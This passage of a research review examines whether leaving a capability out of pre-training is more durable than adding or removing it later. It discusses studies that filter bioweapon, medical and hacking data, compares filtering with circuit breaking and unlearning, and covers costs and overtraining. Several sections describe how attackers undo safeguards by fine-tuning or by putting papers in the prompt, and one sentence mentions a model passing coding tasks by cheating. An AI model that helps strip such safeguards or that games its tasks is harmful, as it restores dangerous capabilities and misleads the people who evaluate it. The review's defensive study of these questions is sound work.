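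The gains also survived RL. Kutasov and colleagues trained smaller Claude models on documents about the constitution, then applied SFT and RL. These models kept their advantage over a version trained without the documents. But the RL rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Training on chemistry, or on coding tasks that a model can pass by cheating, would be a harder test of whether the values last.

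Minder and colleagues argue that post-training can't install values that a model didn't learn in pre-training. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against this. RL on realistic scenarios that called for beneficial traits improved OpenAI's models on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training, and the gains held up under adversarial pressure. A defender of the persona account could reply that a model pre-trained on trillions of tokens has already learned to represent many decent characters, so RL only had to select one. If so, the special reflections may matter less for large models, whose ordinary training text includes many people explaining why they did the right thing.

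## Does leaving a dangerous capability out of pre-training keep it out?

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, and deliberately harmful training mostly removes its refusals. But if the model never read the dangerous material in pre-training, an attacker would also have to teach it that material, which should be slow and expensive if fine-tuning teaches new abilities only weakly. Experiments that filter dangerous material out of pre-training data therefore test how well fine-tuning can teach a missing ability.

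### Filtering out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. A language model compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms from research papers on the unwanted subjects, and a word search flagged any document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the pre-training documents. The strong filter deleted every flagged document. The weak filter did the same in pre-training, but in mid-training a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept the ones it judged harmless. Even the most thorough version of this filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

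O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions that experts wrote as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons-related biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. In a second version, the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the other three. Random guessing would score 25% on either version.

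| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Filtering removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing on the first version of the test and left almost no detectable knowledge on the second. General ability hardly changed. But the unfiltered model didn't know much biology either, because the researchers settled for one that scored just over 50% on the original test.

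They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pre-training. It trains a small add-on that scrambles the model's internal activity on harmful text and leaves its activity on other text alone. Before any attack, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions.

The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on research text about the unwanted subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with only the post-training safeguards. Harmless training on Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it didn't improve the filtered models' biology scores. Jain and colleagues' wrapper account predicts this pattern, since circuit breaking hides knowledge that the model still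 has, while a filtered model has little such knowledge to recover.

### How much text an attacker would need

Most of a filtered model's protection may come from the amount of text it is missing, so the experiment doesn't show that late teaching is less efficient per token. If the documents that the strong filter removed were of average length, they came to about 47 billion tokens, roughly 150 times what the attack supplied. Much of that text was probably ordinary medicine and biology, so the ratio for relevant text is lower, but the unfiltered model was still trained on far more text about the subject. Timing alone would probably matter less than the amount of text, since early mixing lowered the final loss by 2% at most in DatologyAI's experiments.

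O'Brien and colleagues caution that their figure of 300 million tokens is not a lot of training, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to obtain. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and those cover only a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. This is a reasonable argument about amateurs, but a well-funded group could pay that much.

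An easier way to restore the capability is to put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the help of a particular paper's abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, and combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. No combination of defences worked when an attacker both trained the model further and supplied the abstract. The researchers add that someone who can find the right text could read it themselves, so the model may not be adding much. A company that keeps its weights private could even use this weakness by giving vetted users a filtered model together with a database of sensitive research.

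Besides withholding text, developers can train a model to get worse at predicting it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) interrupted pre-training on filtered data with updates that raised the model's loss on medical text. At 1 billion parameters, this model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone did. Stronger suppression also somewhat reduced accuracy on the text the researchers wanted to keep, though this trade-off improved as the models grew.

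### Filtering words instead of documents

Deleting whole documents discards useful text when only a sentence or two is a problem, and it can miss short passages in documents that look harmless. For example, OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some French from passages quoted on English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A small classifier marked the medical tokens, which they then handled in one of two ways. With masking, the model read the marked tokens but was not trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder replaced them.

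Rathi and Radford express the effect as a slowdown. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. For the largest models, filtering documents gave a slowdown of about 30 and removing tokens gave more than 7,000. The larger figure is less exact because it seems to be extrapolated beyond the models they trained. If training tokens grew in proportion to model size, the smallest unfiltered model used about 1/870 of the largest one's compute. The general result is clearer from exam questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical sets, and they did slightly worse than the unfiltered models in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

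Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text each kind of model needed to match an unfiltered one. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's representations of a subject. In the largest models, reversing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as reversing RMU, while masking took 3 times as many and removal 13 times as many.

The figure of 1.5 is far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, although both concern document filtering. The two studies used different baseline safeguards, subject areas and endpoints, and Rathi and Radford's models were smaller. The tenfold advantage may therefore not hold for document filtering in general.

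Two of their findings count against the idea that late learning is always weak. Larger models needed less medical fine-tuning to catch up, as a share of their pre-training, whether the defence was filtering or unlearning. Unlearning weakened faster with size than filtering did, so filtering's advantage grew. Rathi and Radford also conclude that a developer could train the missing subject back into a filtered model fairly efficiently, for release to trusted users, while an outsider would still find this hard. So a filtered model can learn the subject later if whoever trains it has enough of the right text.

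The researchers warn that the protection from filtering might not keep improving with scale. A sufficiently capable model could learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from examples in a prompt. Even a small rise in the classifier's labelling errors also made filtering much less effective, although the researchers could make up for a poor classifier by deleting far more text and training a larger model on what was left.

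### Hacking skill without hacking data

A model can't work out the details of a particular virus experiment from general principles, so it has to learn them from some source. Finding a flaw in a program, by contrast, draws on the same abilities as writing and debugging one.

The Chinese laboratory Moonshot provided a commercial example in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model intended for public download. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyberattack material from its training data and RL tasks but kept general coding material. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor scored only 33%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

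With the removal, the score rose by 48 points from one model to the next instead of 57.5, so about five-sixths of the gain remained. The removal looks more effective when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Sizeable differences in ability can produce similar scores near the top of a test, so a harder test might have separated the two versions more.

This case isn't a clean test of pre-training filtering because Moonshot took the material out of mid-training and RL, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the models' similar size that K3.1 Pro shares a base with its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in having had much more RL. If so, the base model's pre-training probably included a good deal of web text about software flaws, and Moonshot left out only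 the later training on them.

Most of the large rise over Kimi K3 therefore came from something other than the removed material, and the obvious candidate is more RL on ordinary tasks. This matches the results on combining skills, where RL worked best when a model could already carry out the separate steps. A good programming model constantly practises reading unfamiliar code, guessing where it will fail and running it to check. A developer could remove those skills too, but few customers would want the resulting model.

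Deciding which text to remove is also difficult. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences, but notes that researchers have not yet established which training content produces which capabilities. A biology filter can look for technical terms, but the text that makes a model good at hacking may include ordinary bug reports and programming lessons that never mention an attack.

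### When harmful text helps

Filtering can also backfire when the aim is to change how a model behaves. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens of clean web text. They added posts from 4chan, a largely unmoderated forum known for abusive content, which made up from 0% to 25% of the data, depending on the version. They trained each version twice.

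They reason that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so concepts must share neurons. In a toy model, the rarest concepts overlapped most with others. If toxicity is rare in the training text, suppressing it may therefore disrupt unrelated abilities. More toxic text should give the model a more separate representation of toxicity, which is easier to adjust. The evidence from inside the larger models is modest. Linear probes detected toxic text only about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the model trained with 25% forum posts.

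The effect on behaviour was much larger. The table compares training on clean data with training on a mix containing 10% forum posts. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on continuations of two sets of prompts. Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. The last column is the loss on ordinary web text.

| Pre-training data | Treatment afterwards | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
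|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% forum posts | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% forum posts | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Preference tuning | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% forum posts | Preference tuning | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without steering, the model trained on forum posts was more toxic than the one trained on clean text. With the same steering applied to both, it was less toxic, with almost no additional loss. Supervised fine-tuning produced a similar but much smaller benefit, less than 3 points on either set of prompts. Past 10%, adding more forum posts made the steered model more toxic again, though it remained less toxic than the one trained on clean text.

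This gives some support to the idea that early exposure makes later training more effective, since detoxification after pre-training worked better on a model that had learned about toxicity during pre-training. But Li and colleagues didn't fine-tune the detoxified models on anything else, so the experiment can't show that the improvement lasts through further fine-tuning.

The result seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding that removing medical tokens made refusals easier to teach. After refusal training, their filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, but declined other questions no more often. Rathi and Radford explain that the filtered model only had to tell familiar from unfamiliar text. Recognising toxicity is harder because insults are usually made of ordinary words. The filtered model also struggled to tell neurology from infectious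 disease, so it could learn to refuse everything medical but would have trouble refusing one branch of medicine while helping with another.

O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but fails for tendencies such as toxicity or complying with harmful requests, which don't require special facts. They found that filtered versions of Maini and colleagues' models didn't consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones. Models trained only on safe text had also complied with more harmful requests. The division isn't perfect, because filtering out text about AI reduced misaligned choices, though less than adding good examples did.

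It also matters who controls the finished model. A company that keeps its weights private can apply steering every time the model runs, so it can include some toxic text in pre-training. Anyone who downloads a model can leave the steering out, and the model will then be more toxic than one trained on clean data. Filtering out dangerous facts, by contrast, helps most when developers release the weights, because outsiders can remove every other safeguard.

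## When is fine-tuning the better choice?

Most of the evidence for building capabilities into pre-training comes from groups that could pre-train models from scratch. Few organisations can afford that, and those that can may not want to repeat it whenever they find a mistake or change a rule. Fine-tuning is also enough for some abilities, because the base model already has most of what it needs.

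### What a training run costs

Tice and colleagues estimate that their 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 20,000 chip-hours from start to finish. They used GH200s, which are from the same generation as the H100, and assumed a price of $1.75 an hour, or $35,000 in total. Rental prices have risen since. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also gives a median advertised price of $3.53 for mid-October. The same run would cost about $55,000 at $2.74 an hour and about $71,000 at $3.53.

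A study needs several such runs. O'Brien and colleagues did all the pre-training for their filtering experiments under a computing contract worth $476,000.

A small fine-tuning run costs very little compared with pre-training. In *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), supervised fine-tuning took under two hours on four H200 chips, or fewer than eight chip-hours. Even at $10 per chip-hour, that is less than $80.

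The gap is narrower for larger models that write long answers. Ettinger and colleagues documented how long each stage of Olmo 3 took. The table converts these times to chip-hours, priced at $2.74 each. The two rows for the 7-billion-parameter model are based on its training speed of 7,700 tokens per second per chip.

| Job | H100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model, trial of one dataset on 10 billion tokens | 360 | $1,000 |
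| 32B model, one supervised fine-tuning run | 9,200 | $25,000 |
| 32B model, two mid-training runs | 37,000 | $101,000 |
| 32B model, 21 extra days of RL | 113,000 | $309,000 |
| 7B model, pre-training | 214,000 | $586,000 |
| 32B model, pre-training | 977,000 | $2.7 million |

Ettinger and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning at four learning rates, so that stage used as much compute as mid-training. They explain that they had to search for good settings by trial because the theory of post-training is less developed. Their extra RL alone used more than five times as much compute as training Tice and colleagues' entire model. Fine-tuning therefore takes little compute for narrow changes and short answers, but a lot for building a strong reasoning model.

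Companies with the strongest models rarely publish their training costs. Among open models, Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the whole 56-day effort for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 cost $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour, and they cite $5.576 million for DeepSeek's V3. They warn that figures for pre-training alone leave out the cost of post-training and repeated evaluation.

### Mistakes, new rules and borrowed models

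Short training runs let developers find mistakes while they are still easy to fix. Ettinger and colleagues added the special markers that separate the turns of a chat to the mid-training data. The model began printing the markers in its answers, and its score on school mathematics fell from 49.4% to zero, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. When they wrote the same chat format in ordinary text, the score was 46.0%. They decided to leave the markers out until supervised fine-tuning. The problem would have been much harder to fix if they had discovered it after weeks of pre-training.

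Some information also doesn't exist until after pre-training ends. A company may change its refund policy or withdraw a product, or a government may pass a law. Slocum and colleagues used about 40 million tokens to teach a model one recent event. At Olmo 3's training speed, training a 7-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take under an hour and a half on one H100 and cost about $4. Writing the documents would probably cost more than training on them.

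Organisations without a pre-training budget must add capabilities by fine-tuning, but they can start from a free model that cost its developer millions of dollars. They can replay general text to limit forgetting, and distil from a safer model to gain some of the durability of early safety training. The drawback is that they inherit whatever the original developer left out. Retraining from scratch makes commercial sense mainly for a specialist model that will generate hundreds of billions of tokens.

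### When a few examples are enough

If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, fine-tuning on a small set of examples should be enough to shape a model's behaviour. LIMA fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 examples, and the resulting model was strong at following instructions.

Later researchers supported the idea in different ways. Some needed few examples, some changed few weights, and others left the weights alone and wrote a better prompt. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* puts all three on one scale by asking how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score:

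complexity of a task at score δ, given a model = length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, and its length is measured in bits. The researchers used the model itself to compress any examples, so a token takes one bit if the model gives it a probability of 50% and 6.6 bits if the probability is 1%. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, so their figures are upper limits.

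Base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school mathematics without help, but a program of only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. Another program of under 500 bytes raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score on English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4. These methods depended on pre-training, and none scored above 1.1% on the mathematics when starting from random weights.

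The hypothesis holds less well at the top of the performance range. A 151-kilobyte program brought the larger Olmo model to 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that, which suggests that further gains require far more information. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, kept improving at mathematics until the program reached about 6 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the model's weights at 16 bits each, so the change was no longer small.

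Critics had already found that scores keep rising as fine-tuning data grows well beyond a thousand examples. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* addresses this finding by making the target score part of the definition. This resolves the argument partly by weakening the claim. The paper sets no limit on how long a "short" program can be or how low a "high" score can be, so the hypothesis becomes a matter of degree for each task.

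*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a change as superficial if it alters only the model's output layer, the last step that turns internal activity into token probabilities. Such changes were enough to make a model safe and less toxic, which fits the evidence that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens, but they fell short on mathematics and on a test of truthfulness. The output layer is a rather arbitrary cutoff, though, and training only that layer gave neither the shortest programs nor the best scores in the later study.

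### Tasks the base model could not do

In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) found that fine-tuning helped most on tasks the base model could not yet do, which is not what one might expect if fine-tuning only brings out existing abilities. They fine-tuned snapshots from the pre-training of OLMo-1B on a range of tasks and tested them on 18 datasets. They also checked some results on the finished 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

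Fine-tuning helped on only some of the datasets. It added nothing at any snapshot on those where the base model improved early in pre-training, such as choosing a sensible ending for a short passage. On others, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the base model never improved, even with worked examples in the prompt, but fine-tuning produced large gains at every snapshot.

Fine-tuning doesn't seem to have created this ability on its own. Later snapshots did better after fine-tuning than earlier ones, even though the base model's own score hadn't changed, so pre-training must have been adding something useful that the test couldn't detect until after fine-tuning. A base model that scores near chance may therefore still have the ingredients of a skill, and a developer may learn more from a cheap fine-tuning trial than from testing the base model.

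Fine-tuning brought these gains but also caused forgetting. Models fine-tuned on classification, where the answer is a label, scored on average 61.4% lower on writing tasks than models with no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on writing tasks left classification scores almost unchanged, but the base model was guessing on many of those tests, so its scores on them could not fall much.

### Too much pre-training

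Sun and Dredze found that the benefit of more pre-training eventually levelled off. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that more pre-training can even make a fine-tuned model worse. They also fine-tuned snapshots of OLMo-1B, using conversations with an assistant. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on several tests of reasoning and common sense. It performed at the level of a model with half as much pre-training. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, though the losses they measured are modest.

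The experiments showed no such reversal in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the small model. If the ratio is what matters, which the experiments don't establish, the reversal would begin at around 16 trillion tokens in a 7-billion-parameter model. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version was trained on 15 trillion, which is not far off.

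The snapshots all came from one training run with a falling learning rate, so later snapshots were also taken at lower rates. To separate the effects of training length and learning rate, Springer and colleagues pre-trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the rate to zero each time. They added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with more pre-training, and eventually the extra damage outweighed the improvement from training longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

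They explain this growing sensitivity with a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also gives noise something to damage. In a network with d dimensions and noise of size γ, the loss after noise changes by:

2dγ²σ − σ²

A feature is worth learning only if its strength σ is greater than 2dγ², where d is the number of dimensions and γ is the noise level. With 100 dimensions and noise of 0.05, the threshold is 0.5, so learning any weaker feature leaves the network worse off once the noise is added. During long pre-training, the network learns weaker and weaker features, and these are the ones that later changes spoil.

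Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute catastrophic overtraining to the falling learning rate during pre-training. Sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss around a model's weights. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature h, a step at learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηh, so the distance shrinks only if h is below 2/η. A high learning rate therefore keeps a model out of sharp regions, and lowering the rate lets it settle into them. Fine-tuning then does more damage because the same change in the weights changes the loss more. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that no one has proved that large language models follow this pattern exactly.

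They also fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at different learning rates and compared them at the same fine-tuning loss. Models trained at higher rates lost more general ability, and their internal activity moved further from the base model's. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* likewise finds that a lower learning rate greatly reduces the damage while keeping performance on the new subject comparable.

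The low learning rate that protects old abilities may also make new ones shallow. Jain and colleagues found the clearest wrappers at very low learning rates.

Developers who control pre-training can also adjust its settings so that the model fine-tunes better. Yano et al. (2026), in *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, did not lower the learning rate during pre-training and got models that fine-tuned better, although lowering it improves scores at the end of pre-training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that stronger weight decay in pre-training, which pulls the weights more strongly towards zero, led to better results on six reasoning datasets after fine-tuning. The best base model was not always the best after fine-tuning. Overtraining therefore seems to be at least partly a problem of settings, and it is a poor reason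 to cut pre-training short in larger models. But because of it, developers should choose a base model by how well it fine-tunes.

### Mid-training as the usual compromise

Mid-training offers some of the advantages of both stages. It is long enough for billions of tokens of new material and keeps general text in the mix, yet it is short enough to repeat. For Olmo 3, each run covered 100 billion tokens:

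| Material | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages and scientific papers | 32% |
| Code | 20% |
| Mathematics, machine-written | 19% |
| Questions and answers, machine-written | 14% |
| Worked reasoning | 8% |
| Instructions with answers | 6% |

Ettinger and colleagues chose these ingredients by testing them. They typically trained one model on 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset and 5 billion of web text, and compared it with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. For mathematics alone, they tested 25 sources in 80 trials. They combined the best sources into full 100-billion-token mixes, then fine-tuned the resulting models to check that the gains remained. Between the first and fifth mixes, the average score rose from 49.7 to 53.1 before fine-tuning and, on a different set of tests, from 35.2 to 37.3 after it.

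Two deliberately lopsided mixes show how much this short stage can change:

| Mix | Science questions | Other multiple choice | Open questions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematics, code or reasoning | 66.3 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| No questions and answers or instructions | 62.5 | 69.6 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 35.6 |
| Final mix | 66.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 57.3 | 31.2 |

Mid-training used less than 2% of the training tokens and more than doubled the mathematics score, though it slightly lowered some other scores. Including worked reasoning and instructions in the data raised scores on every group of tests, even before post-training. Mathematics rose from 43.1 to 48.7 and code from 23.3 to 24.4 with the total number of tokens held constant. Because mid-training was short, repeating it took little compute. The developers ran it twice for the 32-billion-parameter model,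 using different random seeds, and averaged the two sets of weights. This raised the mathematics score by 2.9 points over one run and 1.6 over the other.

At an even later stage, Olmo 3 gained a core capability, the ability to process long inputs. It handled at most 8,192 tokens at a time during pre-training and mid-training. Training on another 50 to 100 billion tokens, rich in long documents, raised this limit to 65,536. For the larger model, this took about a day on 1,024 chips, and the result rivalled similar-sized models from Alibaba, Google and Mistral on tests with long inputs.

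These trials compare different data added at the same late point in training, so they don't show whether spreading the mathematics through all 5.5 trillion tokens would have worked better. Developers rarely test this because, at the 32-billion-parameter scale, the early version would take about 50 times as much compute as another mid-training run.
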